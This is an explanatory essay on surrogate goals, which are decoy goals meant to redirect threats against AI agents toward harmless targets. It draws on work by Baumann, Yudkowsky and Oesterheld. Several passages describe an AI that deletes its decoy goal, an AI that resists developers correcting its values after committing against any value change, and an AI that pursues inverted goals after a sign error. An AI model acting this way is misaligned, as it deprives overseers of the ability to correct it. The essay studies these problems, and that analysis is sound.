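# Surrogate goals as a way to redirect threats toward harmless targets

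## Why executed threats are the problem to be solved

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an agent adopts, or that its designers give it, so that anyone who threatens the agent will target that goal instead of what the agent already cared about. Almost any goal will do, provided its violation harms nobody. Baumann's 2017 post *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, which introduced the name, uses the goal of preventing the existence of a platinum sphere of one exact size. The idea comes from research on how to prevent extreme suffering. It mostly concerns future AI systems, because a designer can give a machine a new goal far more easily than a person can adopt one by choice. A difficulty in all the work on surrogate goals is deciding how much the agent should care about the surrogate compared with its original goals. Threateners will ignore the surrogate if the agent cares too little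 about it, but will have more leverage than before if the agent cares too much.

### What counts as a threat

Alice is the agent who receives a threat, and Bob is the agent who makes it. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents built on large language models (LLMs), gives an example from business. Bob tells Alice that he will spend $100 on negative advertising about her company unless she pulls out of the local market. This is a threat because the ads would harm Alice and Bob would not want to run them if he weren't trying to make her meet his demand.

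If Bob offers Alice $100 to leave the market and she refuses, she is as well off as she was before the offer. But if he threatens her, she refuses, and he carries out the threat, she ends up worse off than if he had never made it.

Bob also isn't making a threat, in this sense, when he announces something he wants to do anyway. If the ads would bring him $300 worth of customers, he has a good reason to run them whatever Alice does, and if he agrees to hold off for a price, he is selling her something. This matters because a surrogate can only stand in for an act that Bob values as leverage. If Bob only wants Alice out of the market, he might settle for burning $100 in front of her, but he won't if he wants the customers.

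A post on Baumann's website, *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, gives a cleaner example. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Bob has a button that would destroy all of Alice's money at a cost to himself of $500, and he says he will press it unless she sends him $1,000. If she pays, he has $11,000 and she has $9,000. If she refuses and he presses it, he has $9,500 and she has nothing. Bob prefers payment to nothing happening, and Alice prefers nothing happening to paying, but pressing the button is the worst outcome for both.

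The post's rule of thumb is that extortion only works well if Bob stands to gain more than he risks, if Alice would lose less by conceding than the further amount she would lose if he carried out the threat, and if carrying it out would hurt her more than him. The button example easily meets all three conditions. Bob stands to gain $1,000 and risks $500. Conceding would cost Alice $1,000, and she would lose $9,000 more than that if Bob pressed the button. Pressing it would cost her $10,000 and him $500.

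### How a threat comes to be executed

Once Alice has refused, Bob has no obvious reason to press the button, since doing so gets him nothing and costs him $500. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) models the situation as a sequence in which Bob decides whether to threaten, Alice decides whether to concede, and Bob then decides whether to carry out the threat. At the last step, Bob won't carry it out, so Alice has no reason to concede, and Bob therefore has no reason to threaten. Game theorists call a set of strategies that survives this backward reasoning at every step a subgame perfect equilibrium, and no such equilibrium in this game contains an executed threat.

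Bob lacks credibility in that story, meaning that the other side has no reason to believe he will do what he says. He can gain it through commitment, by acting beforehand to remove the option of backing down or to make backing down worse for him than going ahead. For example, he might wire the button to a timer that only Alice's payment will stop. Reputation can also make him credible if he deals with many people and has kept his word before. People also don't always calculate what benefits them. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can reject the split, which leaves both with nothing. People typically reject unfair splits even though rejection costs them money, and Clifton treats this as equivalent to carrying out a threat in a single encounter.

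Credibility explains why Alice might concede, but not why Bob would ever execute his threat, since she will presumably pay if she can see the timer. *Research priorities for preventing threats*, another post on the same site, has a footnote about agents who predict each other perfectly. If Bob foresees that Alice will concede, he never has to execute the threat, and if he foresees that she won't, he never makes it. A reader replied under the post that Bob could commit to threatening Alice whatever sort of agent she is, and make this believable by declining to inspect her, and that Alice could do the same with a commitment never to give in. So execution seems to require some ignorance, but the agents may have reasons to stay ignorant.

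Bob gains from looking committed to his threat whether or not he is, so his claim to be committed is weak evidence, and Alice has to guess whether he is bluffing. Suppose she would lose 40 by conceding and 100 if Bob carried out the threat. If she thinks there is a probability *q* that he is committed, her expected loss from refusing is 100*q*, so she does better to refuse whenever *q* is below 0.4. Refusing can be the right decision on the evidence she has even when Bob is committed to carrying out the threat.

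Bob is also uncertain. Suppose half the people in Alice's position would lose 40 by conceding and the other half would lose 120, and Bob can't tell which half a target belongs to. Those who would lose 120 will refuse even a threat they fully believe, because they would lose only 100 if Bob executed it. If Bob gains 40 from a concession and loses 10 from executing a threat, then threatening everybody gains him an average of 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 10 = 15 per threat. He therefore makes the threats, knowing that he will have to execute half of them. The people who would refuse can't deter him by saying so, because everyone else would say the same thing.

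This pattern is familiar from the study of war. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) argues that, under very broad conditions, there is a settlement both states would prefer to fighting. It gives essentially two reasons why rational leaders might still fail to reach it. They may have private information about their strength and resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to the terms of a deal.

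A greater ability to make binding commitments does not straightforwardly solve the problem, because commitments can conflict. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a 2026 plan for studying changes to bargaining that leave no party worse off no matter how they would have bargained, describes two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in their demands before seeing the other's, and the demands add up to 120%. Each system could instead commit to demanding 60% unless the other has already made an incompatible commitment. But an agent that will back down in that case gives others a reason to demand a lot, and DiGiovanni points out that it may keep the unconditional commitment for this reason.

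Clifton compares this kind of race to the game of Chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other and each would like to be the first to throw the steering wheel out of the window. In Clifton's illustrative payoffs for a threat, Bob gets 5 and Alice −5 if he threatens and she gives in, Bob gets −2 and Alice −10 if he threatens and she refuses, and both get 0 if he makes no threat. There are two stable outcomes. Either Bob threatens and Alice gives in, which Bob prefers, or Alice is committed to refusing and Bob makes no threat, which Alice prefers. If each commits to their preferred outcome before learning what the other has done, Bob gets −2 and Alice −10. Observing each other more closely can reduce or increase this danger. A country that watches its rival may notice a doomsday device under construction and hold back from building its own, but being watched also gives each side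 more reason to commit, since there is little point in throwing out the steering wheel unless the other driver can see it.

Both sides lose when a threat is executed, however that comes about. Clifton's essay on artificial general intelligence, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, defines costly conflict as a case where another available outcome would have been better for every agent involved. If Bob carries out a threat against Alice, both would have been better off if she had conceded or if he had never made the threat. This leaves room for a surrogate goal. Bob gains nothing from the harm itself, so he needn't object to an arrangement that removes it without changing his bargaining position.

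### Why suffering-risk researchers took this up

The people who developed surrogate goals were concerned with suffering risks, or s-risks, which involve far greater harm than the $100 loss and damage to a company's name in a quarrel over a local market. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* defines them as risks of events that cause suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", a definition taken from an earlier essay by Althaus and Gloor. The guide calls an s-risk incidental when the suffering is an unintended consequence of pursuing some large goal, natural when no agent intervenes, and agential when intelligent beings cause the harm on purpose. Sadism and hatred are the obvious sources of agential s-risks. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research organisation, adds that the parties to an escalating war might threaten to bring about worst-case outcomes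 to make the other side yield.

This can happen even if Bob isn't cruel. He picks the act for its effect on Alice's decision, so he has reason to look for whatever she most wants to avoid. A utility function describes an agent's preferences by assigning a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. The outcomes with the lowest numbers in Alice's utility function are the most useful to a threatener. If she most wants to prevent mass suffering, or acts for people who do, then Bob should threaten to create mass suffering. Baumann applies this to an AI system that controls valuable resources and has learned human preferences from human behaviour. Another AI system trying to extort it might find that the most effective threats are violations of those preferences, such as killing people.

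Several factors limit this danger. Bigger threats tend to take more resources to carry out, and *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* acknowledges that a threatener who can choose the size of a threat won't necessarily choose the largest. Criminal law currently seems to limit extortion reasonably well, and an agent that hides its values makes the most effective threat harder to find. Nobody knows how likely serious threats are. *Research priorities for preventing threats* ranks threats among the most plausible ways for an s-risk to come about, but lists as an open question whether serious ones are too improbable to deserve priority. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, guesses that s-risks are very unlikely, and much less likely than human extinction. The argument about incentives supports a conclusion about how bad an executed threat could be, but very little about how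 often one would occur.

### Alice's and Bob's expected results

A small example separates the harm from executing a threat from the harm from giving in to it. If Alice concedes, she loses 40 and Bob gains 40. If Bob executes the threat, Alice loses 100 and Bob loses 10. If Bob makes no threat, both get 0. Bob has committed himself and executes the threat whenever Alice refuses, but Alice can't be certain of that. In three cases out of ten, she judges from what she can observe that the chance of execution is below 0.4, and she refuses. She therefore concedes with probability 0.7.

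| What happens | Probability | Alice | Bob | Share of Alice's expected result | Share of Bob's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice concedes | 0.7 | −40 | +40 | −28 | +28 |
| Alice refuses, Bob executes | 0.3 | −100 | −10 | −30 | −3 |
| Total | 1.0 | | | −58 | +25 |

Bob expects to gain 25 from a threat, so he makes it. At a concession rate of 0.2, his expected gain from concession (0.2 × 40 = 8) would equal his expected loss from execution (0.8 × 10 = 8), so he would still make the threat at any rate above that.

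Alice concedes more often than threats are executed, but executions still account for 30 of the 58 she expects to lose. Their share can grow with a larger threat, even if she refuses far less often. If the harm rises from 100 to 10,000, and Alice is so frightened that she refuses only one time in a hundred, she expects to lose about 40 to concessions and 100 to executions. Concessions are therefore a minor concern for someone worried about astronomical harms.

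If Alice had a surrogate goal and Bob aimed all his threats at it, carrying them out would no longer damage anything she originally cared about, and the loss of 30 would disappear. The loss of 28 would remain, as Baumann acknowledges, because Alice would still hand over 40 in seven cases out of ten.

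## First versions, in which the decoy is the worst possible outcome

Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in 2016, in unpublished work, while at the Foundational Research Institute, now the Center on Long-Term Risk. This history comes from the Center's research list, *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann, who worked at the same institute, heard the idea from Oesterheld in conversation and wrote the first public account of it, which is mostly about threats. His post won $2,000 in a prize round that ran from 3 November to 31 December 2017. In *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*, the judges, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018), called the idea of adding failsafes to an AI's utility function promising.

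Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, independently reached a similar idea. He described it in the wiki article *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, 2017), which he last edited on 5 December 2017 and may have written earlier. He too wanted protection against extortion, but he also worried about a fault inside the AI that would make it pursue the opposite of its goal.

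### One decoy for two dangers

A hyperexistential risk, in Yudkowsky's sense, is the risk that an AI brings about something worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. Suppose developers write down a complete and correct account of human values, *V*, and build an AI, Alice, to maximise it. The most effective threat against Alice is then to bring about the worst future according to *V*. If an error puts a minus sign in front of *V*, Alice will work towards that future herself.

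Sign errors do happen. When OpenAI was training its language model GPT-2 on human ratings, a bug reversed the sign of the reward. OpenAI had told its raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon learned to write nothing else. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed a second term in the training objective, so the text stayed fluent. The researchers were asleep during training and found out only when it had finished.

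Yudkowsky considers giving Alice the utility function *U* = *V* + *W*, where *W* makes one meaningless event, the existence of a piece of paper bearing a particular number, the worst thing that can happen. The number is the hash of the word "Nopenopenope", plus 17. A hash function turns any text into a long and effectively unpredictable number, so nobody is going to write this one down by accident. If a cosmic ray flips the sign of *U*, Alice fills the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. An extortionist would also threaten to make the paper.

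For this to work against a flipped sign, *W* has to fall with every sheet printed. Suppose Alice controls a million units of resources. Each unit she spends on causing suffering lowers *V* by 1, and each unit she spends on printing lowers *W* by 10. With her sign flipped, she wants *U* as low as possible, so she spends everything on printing. But if the first sheet lowers *W* by 10 million and further sheets make no difference, she will print one sheet and spend the other 999,999 units on causing suffering.

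Where the error occurs also matters. If it reverses *V* before *W* is added, Alice maximises −*V* + *W*. She then tries to create as much suffering as she can while still trying to prevent anyone from writing the number down.

The two dangers also require different weights for the decoy. A flipped AI seeks the lowest-value outcome it can reach, so only a decoy that ranks below everything else will divert it. Bob, the extortionist, considers what each threat would require of him and how Alice would respond, so he might threaten a decoy even if it isn't the worst thing in her utility function. Yudkowsky's *W* has to guard against both dangers, so it needs the dominant weight, even though this gives a good deal of leverage to anyone who can create *W*, which takes only a pen.

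### Why Alice would delete the decoy

Yudkowsky rejects this patch because *U* is not reflectively consistent. A utility function is reflectively consistent if an agent that has it would choose the same function when deciding what it or its successors will value. Most goals pass this test. For example, an AI that wants paperclips will build successors that want paperclips, since that is a good way to get more paperclips.

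Now suppose Alice is designing her successor and judges the options by *U*. Nobody wants the dreaded paper for its own sake. An extortionist might create it because she dreads it, or a fault might reverse her preferences and lead her to create it, but either would require *W* to be part of her utility function. If her successor lacks *W*, the paper will almost certainly never exist. So the more Alice cares about preventing the paper, the more reason she has to leave *W* out of her successor's utility function.

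Deleting *W* has a downside for Alice, because Bob will go back to threatening the things *V* values, which she also cares about. Suppose there is a 1% chance that somebody will carry out a threat against her, whatever its target. Carrying out a default threat would lower *V* by 1,000, and carrying out a threat against the decoy would lower *W* by 10,000. The table compares her options, leaving out what she loses by conceding.

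| What Alice does | What an executed threat hits | Expected loss judged by *U* | Expected loss judged by *V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps *W* | The decoy | 100 | 0 |
| Deletes *W* | What people value | 10 | 10 |
| Adds a second, worse decoy | The second decoy | 0 | 0 |

Alice prefers deleting *W* to keeping it, while the people who built her would want her to keep it. If an executed threat lowered *W* by only 500, she would lose 5 by keeping it and still lose 10 by deleting it, so she would rather keep it. On these assumptions, Yudkowsky's objection applies when the decoy outweighs what it protects, and unfortunately the decoy has to do so to guard against a flipped sign.

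Baumann raises a further difficulty, shown in the last row of the table, when discussing Yudkowsky's objection. Once Alice cares about the paper, she has the same reason to protect it that her designers had to protect *V*. She can add a second decoy that she dreads even more, since by her present standards carrying out a threat against it would do no harm. But once she dreads the second decoy, she has a reason to add a third. Giving a decoy less weight doesn't prevent this regress, because at any weight she would rather have threats target something she doesn't yet care about.

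The regress is less harmful than deletion, because an executed threat never affects *V* as long as every decoy in the series is harmless. But Bob has to know which decoy is current. If he loses track, he may go back to threatening the original goal, which he can be fairly sure still matters to her.

### Yudkowsky's other two proposals

Yudkowsky then revises the patch, suggesting that *W* pick out a kind of event that nobody otherwise cares about but that would happen by itself at least once in the history of the universe. Deleting *W* no longer prevents the event, so Alice has a reason to build successors that will prevent it. The weight on *W* must be low enough that she makes only a small effort at this, since otherwise she would neglect *V* and put everything into prevention.

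Suppose the event will happen unless someone prevents it, Alice loses 1 by preventing it, and the other numbers are as before. Alice now does better to keep *W*. If she keeps it, her expected loss is 101, made up of 1 from prevention and 100 from threats. If she deletes it, her expected loss is 10,010, because the event will happen and Bob will also go back to threatening *V*.

She also has to be able to reduce the event's probability to almost zero. If a one-in-a-thousand chance remains despite her efforts, it adds an expected loss of 10, and she would give up as much as 10 more to remove it. A commenter on Baumann's post therefore asks for an event that Alice can prevent easily and with very little remaining doubt.

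It is less clear that the second patch closes every loophole. Alice could build a successor that prevents natural instances of the event but doesn't mind when somebody causes it to extort her. She would lose 1 to prevention and 10 to threats against *V*, and she would prefer this total of 11 to keeping *W* unchanged. If she also gave the successor another decoy, she would lose only the 1 for prevention. The patch gives her a reason to keep preventing natural instances of the event, but she can do that without staying vulnerable to threats to cause it.

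Yudkowsky prefers a different approach for the first generation of powerful AI, which he envisions as a "Task AGI", a general AI that carries out limited tasks for its operators. He thinks developers should not try to give such a system a complete representation of human values, and should above all leave out the parts that identify outcomes worse than death. They could instead have it avoid all effects on the world except those its operators have approved. A sign error then could not make extreme suffering the system's goal, because the system would contain no description of it.

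His reason is that many simple faults could turn any AI powerful enough to save the world into one that would destroy it. Developers can't remove this danger and can only try to prevent the faults, just as a calculator's maker can only try to prevent the small fault that would turn 34 into −34. Far fewer faults would lead to fates worse than death, because an AI has to identify those fates specifically before it can aim at them. Developers can therefore stay well away from designs that identify them.

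An early system therefore shouldn't try to learn human values in general. Yudkowsky says it might learn from examples labelled by people if they gave death and everything worse the same label, but he warns that some fault might still lead it to the full set of values. Baumann mentions a related proposal by Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, to cut off the utility function at a certain level. Alice would be indifferent between all outcomes below that level, so Bob would gain no leverage by threatening something worse.

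Readers raised two objections under Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a copy of the same article on another site. The first is that such an AI wouldn't care which it got if it had to choose between human extinction and something worse, and wouldn't help a gravely ill person who was begging to die. The second is that values are comparative. To learn that people value being free of pain, a system has to compare that with being in pain, and it is hard to see how it could learn what people want without learning what they want to avoid. This seems to me a serious practical problem for AI systems that learn from human writing, which is full of descriptions of terrible suffering.

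### Baumann's two answers

Baumann accepts that Alice may want to drop the surrogate or protect it with another surrogate, but he doesn't consider the problem insurmountable. He first proposes that she commit to making no further changes to her utility function. She might, for instance, care about keeping the modified function for its own sake.

Alice has no reason to resist this commitment until after she has made it. Before she adds the surrogate, she cares only about *V* and wants the surrogate to stay once she adds it, because removing it would expose *V* again. The commitment must also cover any successor she builds. Otherwise, she could keep her own values fixed and hand control to an AI without the surrogate.

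The commitment against changing values also has to be strong enough. In the table, Alice gains 100 by adding a second decoy, so she must regard changing her values as a loss of more than 100. A surrogate goal with more weight would require a stronger commitment. But an AI that strongly objects to any change in its values will also object when its developers try to correct a mistake in them. Baumann acknowledges in a footnote that it isn't clear how to implement the commitment, and that ruling out all changes may be unwise if there are good but undiscovered reasons for change.

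The comments under his post discuss a simpler version, in which Alice has a rule against modifying this one goal. One objection is that an agent with a strong incentive will look for the closest alternative the rule allows. For example, Alice might change how she makes decisions so that extortion no longer works on her, or shut herself down if she feared the platinum spheres more than she valued surviving.

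Another commenter suggested letting Alice change how much she cares about the spheres, perhaps within fixed limits, while keeping her other preferences fixed relative to one another. She would presumably choose the lower limit immediately, so the designers would in effect be choosing the weight when they set that limit. Another suggestion was to pick a surrogate goal whose violation is about as hard for a threatener to bring about as the outcomes people most want to avoid. Alice would then shut herself down in response to extortion only in roughly the cases where she would also have done so under her original preferences.

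Baumann's second answer requires no change of values. It relies on updateless decision theory, under which an agent chooses the policy (a complete plan for responding to every possible input) that best serves its goals overall. The agent then follows that policy even when a different action would look better at the time.

Suppose Alice cares only about *V*, and Bob threatens to make a platinum sphere unless she hands over something worth 40 to her. If she decides only once she is threatened, she will refuse, because the sphere does her no harm. Bob can foresee this, so he threatens *V* instead, and in the previous section's example she lost 58 on average from such a threat. If her policy is to treat the sphere threat as she would have treated the default threat, and Bob knows it, he can threaten the sphere, and her expected loss is only 28, all of it from conceding. An updateless agent adopts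 the policy because 28 is less than 58, even though each time she concedes she loses 40 that she could have kept by refusing.

This answers Yudkowsky's objection as far as threats are concerned. Alice's utility function contains no *W* for her to delete. She also doesn't mind if Bob makes a sphere, so she has no reason to protect that decoy with a second one, and the regress doesn't start.

Baumann gives this answer on the condition that the surrogate policy is the best one available. If Bob would leave Alice alone once he knew that she refused all threats, she would lose nothing by refusing them all, and an updateless agent would do that. The surrogate policy is attractive when refusal wouldn't deter Bob, perhaps because he can't tell which targets will refuse. He also needs some way of knowing that Alice follows the surrogate policy.

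However, updateless reasoning doesn't protect against a flipped sign. Yudkowsky's decoy diverts a flipped AI because the function the AI minimises includes *W*. An updateless Alice has only *V*, and if an error reverses it, she will look for the policy that makes *V* as low as possible.

### Can a utility function be safe to minimise?

Baumann quotes a general version of the flipped-sign problem from Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety. Miles asked whether there is a utility function that gives good outcomes when an AI maximises it and no bad outcomes when an AI minimises it. Baumann offers surrogate goals as one possible answer, and also likes a construction by Armstrong that has no meaningless decoy.

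Armstrong takes two excellent outcomes, *B*₁ and *B*₂. The utility function gives *B*₁ a value of 1, *B*₂ a value of −1, and everything else 0. An AI that maximises this function aims for *B*₁. If an error flips the sign, the AI aims for *B*₂, which is just as good for people.

Armstrong adds that this holds under certain assumptions about which probabilistic combinations of outcomes the AI can bring about. This is because the function gives an ordinary pleasant future the same value as a horrific one. Suppose one plan has a 51% chance of *B*₁ and a 49% chance of mass suffering, and another has a 50% chance of *B*₁ and a 50% chance of a pleasant future. The first scores 0.51 and the second 0.50, so the AI chooses the first. The problem doesn't arise if the AI can reach *B*₁ with certainty.

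He also gave a version that distinguishes between the outcomes in the middle. Let *X* be a trivial feature of the world that the AI can easily set to 1 or −1, and let *U* now be a utility function with values between 0 and 1. The AI maximises *X* × *U*, so it sets *X* to 1 and makes the world as good as it can. If an error flips the sign of the product, the AI sets *X* to −1 and still makes the world as good as it can. The same happens if the error reverses only *U*, a case in which Yudkowsky's sum can fail badly.

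Extortion raises the earlier difficulty again. Suppose the world has a *U* of 0.8 and *X* is 1, so Alice's score is 0.8. If Bob destroys everything she values, her score falls to 0. If he sets *X* to −1 and she can't set it back, it falls to −0.8, although nobody has been harmed. *X* therefore works as a decoy, but Alice loses more if Bob changes *X* than if he attacks the world, which gives her a reason to build a successor that ignores *X*.

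## The 2017 proposal and its design conditions

In Baumann's example, Alice wants to make money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob can demand money by threatening to kill her. To protect herself, she adds to her utility function the goal of preventing the existence of a platinum sphere with a diameter of exactly 42.82 cm. Baumann writes the new function as *U*′ = *U* + *V*, where *U* is everything she cared about before and *V* is her aversion to the sphere. (In Yudkowsky's sum, *V* stood for human values, which here belong to *U*.) If *V* has enough weight, Bob can threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. If she refuses and he carries out the threat, the sphere exists but Alice is still alive.

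Alice may still give in, since Baumann wants her to respond to sphere threats just as she used to respond to death threats. A malicious Bob may then use what she hands over to become more powerful. But Alice can combine the surrogate goal with other defences. For instance, *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* suggests that a potential target build up resources that are useless to a threatener. If Alice had a PhD instead of money, Bob couldn't extort her even if he could annul the degree, because she would have nothing he wanted.

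People can't easily choose to adopt such a goal, but Baumann thinks a society might instil one in the next generation. In a footnote, Baumann tentatively compares surrogate goals to some people's strong reactions to the burning of flags or holy books, which may stand in for the success of a country or religion. People presumably didn't choose those reactions for that purpose.

### Keeping the surrogate out of ordinary decisions

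An agent that takes on a new goal usually does worse by its old ones, because it spends effort on something else. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent broken windows, she would pay for shutters all over the world. Baumann first suggests choosing a goal about something so rare that it doesn't affect what the agent does unless somebody makes a threat. One example is a platinum sphere of an exact size, which doesn't normally occur in nature. The description could also specify a temperature and replace the sphere with a complicated, irregular shape.

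This rarity also gives Alice a reason to delete the surrogate. Baumann considers it more elegant to use a dormant surrogate, which leaves Alice's utility function unchanged until someone threatens her and a trigger adds *V*. Informally, she minds a platinum sphere only if somebody makes it to carry out a threat, not if a jeweller casts one for a shop window. But that description also fits an Alice who always dreads spheres made by extortionists, and she would have the same reason as before to delete that dread. With a trigger, Alice judges by *U* alone until someone threatens her, so she has no such reason to remove the trigger, according to a footnote in the proposal.

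The trigger has to recognise threats and, in particular, distinguish them from offers of trade. Another post on Baumann's website, *Factors of extortion scenarios*, explains why this is hard. Extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over a sale, because both sides do better by agreeing on a payment than by letting the alternative happen. But an executed threat leaves Alice worse off than some default option, which could be defined as what Bob would have done if he were simply maximising his own utility.

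People can disagree about the default. The post gives the example of a law that punishes anyone who fails to help in an emergency. If a pure egoist would walk past by default, the law is technically extortion, and a detector that applied the definition strictly would classify it as a threat. But the average person benefits from the law and regards it as legitimate, so a detector that followed common opinion would not classify it as a threat.

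If the trigger misses a real threat, Alice ignores Bob, and he learns to threaten her life instead. If it reacts to something that isn't a threat, she may pay a manufacturer to abandon a sphere he wanted to sell. Bob has good reason to make his sphere threats easy to recognise, which should reduce missed threats, but the manufacturer can imitate him and get paid too.

Oesterheld and colleagues include a similar step in one of their methods for language models. The model first checks whether a message contains a threat against the surrogate. If it finds none, it answers the message as it would without a surrogate goal.

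### Preventing threats against both goals

A surrogate goal should also be independent of the original goal. If Alice's surrogate goal were preventing murder, Bob could target both goals with a single death threat. The sphere avoids that overlap, but Bob can still threaten both to kill her and to make the sphere. Baumann points out that Alice can't rule this out just by caring more about the sphere than about her life, since Bob may want his threat to be as big as possible.

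Suppose Alice would lose 100 by dying and another 100 if the sphere existed, and Bob demands something worth 150 to her. Neither threat alone would make her concede, but the two together would, because she would lose 200.

Baumann therefore suggests that her aversion should grow with the size of the sphere and have no upper limit. If Bob wants to make a stronger threat, he can then threaten a bigger sphere instead of adding her life to the threat.

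Whether Bob chooses the bigger sphere depends on how fast her aversion grows with the sphere's size. If it is proportional to the amount of metal, he needs twice as much platinum to make the threat twice as bad. But if it is proportional to the diameter, he needs eight times as much, and adding a death threat might be cheaper.

Removing the upper limit can also give Bob new leverage. If death is the worst thing that can happen to Alice under *U*, no threat could have made her give up more than 100 before, but the threat of a large enough sphere can make her give up any amount. The problem is smaller if the original goal has no obvious limit either, as with preventing suffering, because the surrogate can then grow at the same rate as the goal it protects.

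### What Bob believes about Alice

Bob chooses his threats based on what he thinks Alice cares about. If he wrongly believes that she has adopted the surrogate, he will threaten to make the sphere, and she can refuse without losing anything. So Baumann asks whether she should only pretend to adopt it. The risk is that Bob sees through the pretence and threatens her life.

He might also make the opposite mistake and take a genuine surrogate for a trick. He then threatens her life, and Alice responds much as she would have before, because *U* is still part of her utility function. The surrogate hasn't helped, but she is no worse off than she would be without it.

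This relies on adding the surrogate to the original goals. *Research priorities for preventing threats* mentions that the surrogate could instead replace them, wholly or partly. But if Alice stopped caring about her life, she would refuse to pay to save it, and Bob might kill her if he hadn't heard of the change. A commenter on Baumann's post favours adding the goal for much the same reason, but acknowledges arguments on both sides.

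Once Alice has adopted the surrogate, she has a strong incentive to keep it secret, since the news may lead people to threaten her with spheres. Before she adopts it, she cares only about *U* and wants Bob to know about the change, because the surrogate can protect *U* only if he does. Baumann concludes that it is easier to announce the change before making it. However, Alice would want Bob to believe the announcement even if she didn't intend to follow through, so he needs further evidence.

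Advanced AI might make such evidence available. Bob could run a faithful simulation of Alice to see how she responds to a sphere threat. Her designers could also give her the surrogate goal from the start, so she would never have to prove that her values had changed. Observing her behavior is less useful, because an agent that devotes no resources to its surrogate goal gives observers little reason to believe it has that goal, as Baumann pointed out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018).

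### Threatener-neutrality

Baumann calls a change to Alice's goals threatener-friendly if it makes threats against her more attractive, threatener-hostile if it makes them less attractive, and threatener-neutral if it does neither. He argues for keeping the change as close to neutral as possible.

In the first section's example, Bob gained 40 if Alice conceded and lost 10 if he executed the threat. She conceded with probability 0.7, so he expected to gain 25. Suppose she is just as likely to concede to a sphere threat. If Bob also loses 10 by making the sphere, he again expects 25, and the surrogate is neutral. If he loses only 2, perhaps because making spheres is legal, unlike killing people, he expects 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 2 = 27.4, and the surrogate is friendly.

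If the agent cares equally about both goals, Bob has no reason to prefer the sphere as a target. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and suggest making the agent somewhat less likely to concede to default threats. This change could do harm if the threatener ignores the surrogate, because the agent will then respond differently to a threat against something its principal really values.

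If the sphere costs Bob 50, he expects to gain 13 from threatening to make it and 25 from threatening to kill Alice, so he threatens to kill her and the surrogate has no effect. This leaves him as well off as before, so the surrogate isn't hostile. A surrogate gives Bob another option without taking any away, so it can't reduce his expected gain as long as Alice responds to default threats as she did before.

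A hostile change has to make Alice harder to extort. Baumann's examples are a strong commitment not to give in and a desire to punish extortionists for its own sake. A commenter on the post suggests that deleting a surrogate would also count, since threateners might see it as unfairly improving her bargaining position.

The argument against hostile changes is that they leave threateners worse off, which gives threateners a reason to punish anyone who makes one. Bob would aim the punishment at Alice's original goal, because that is all she cares about while she is deciding whether to change. She could then suffer the harm she was trying to avoid.

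Baumann does not consider this decisive, and thinks some hostile measures might prove valuable. Punishment has the same credibility problem as other threats, though Bob may carry it out as a warning to others. Baumann suggests that an agent adopt a neutral surrogate before trying anything hostile, so that any punishment would already target the surrogate. DiGiovanni likewise writes that surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments.

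Friendly changes give extortionists more resources and can attract threats that nobody would otherwise have made. If a target concedes only one time in ten, a default threat has an expected payoff for Bob of 0.1 × 40 − 0.9 × 10 = −5, so he leaves her alone. If she adopts a surrogate goal and he would lose only 2 by violating it, his expected payoff rises to 0.1 × 40 − 0.9 × 2 = 2.2, and he threatens her. She then loses an average of 4 in concessions, where before she lost nothing. Baumann argues more generally that making threats more attractive is bad for most agents in expectation, because threats harm their targets more than they benefit the threateners.

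### When the cost of a threat changes

A solid platinum sphere 42.82 cm across would weigh about 880 kilograms. Better mining technology might make the sphere cheap to produce, or other uses might take up all the platinum. The cost also varies between threateners, since a refinery owner can borrow the metal from stock while a street robber can't get it at all. Baumann regards this as a serious difficulty, because a surrogate that is neutral today may not be neutral later or for everyone.

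If the sphere becomes cheaper, more people will find it worthwhile to threaten Alice with it. If it becomes more expensive, Bob goes back to threatening her life.

Baumann's solution is to choose a surrogate that becomes easier or harder to threaten under the same conditions as the original goal, while remaining independent of it. The surrogate that Oesterheld and colleagues use does this fairly well, because burning $100 always costs Bob as much as spending it on negative advertising. The two acts could still differ in other ways. For example, Alice might sue him for libel over the ads but not over the burnt money.

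A surrogate goal that resembles the original goal too closely can be less independent of it. Suppose Alice's surrogate goal is to protect a statue of herself in her bedroom. Bob has to get past the same locks and guards to smash the statue as to kill her, so better security makes both threats harder to carry out. But if Bob can reach the statue, he can also reach Alice, and threatening both takes very little extra effort.

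Baumann also considers replacing the single surrogate with a "surrogate goal function", which assigns a surrogate to every possible set of circumstances so that threats stay equally attractive. For example, the size of the sphere that Alice dreads could depend on the price of platinum, so that Bob would always spend as much making it as carrying out a death threat. Bob would need to know the rule and agree with Alice about the circumstances. The rule would also have to account for who he is, including costs that only he knows. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) acknowledges that such uncertainty makes it hard to keep a surrogate neutral while ensuring that threats target it.

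Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) later put a similar requirement on whole games in their formal work, *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. They study commitments that replace one game with another. Once the players have ruled out moves that are always worse for them than some alternative, the new game has the same strategic structure as the old one but better outcomes, so the players should expect to play it in the corresponding way. Baumann likewise wanted a surrogate to change only the result of an executed threat, with Alice and Bob bargaining exactly as before.

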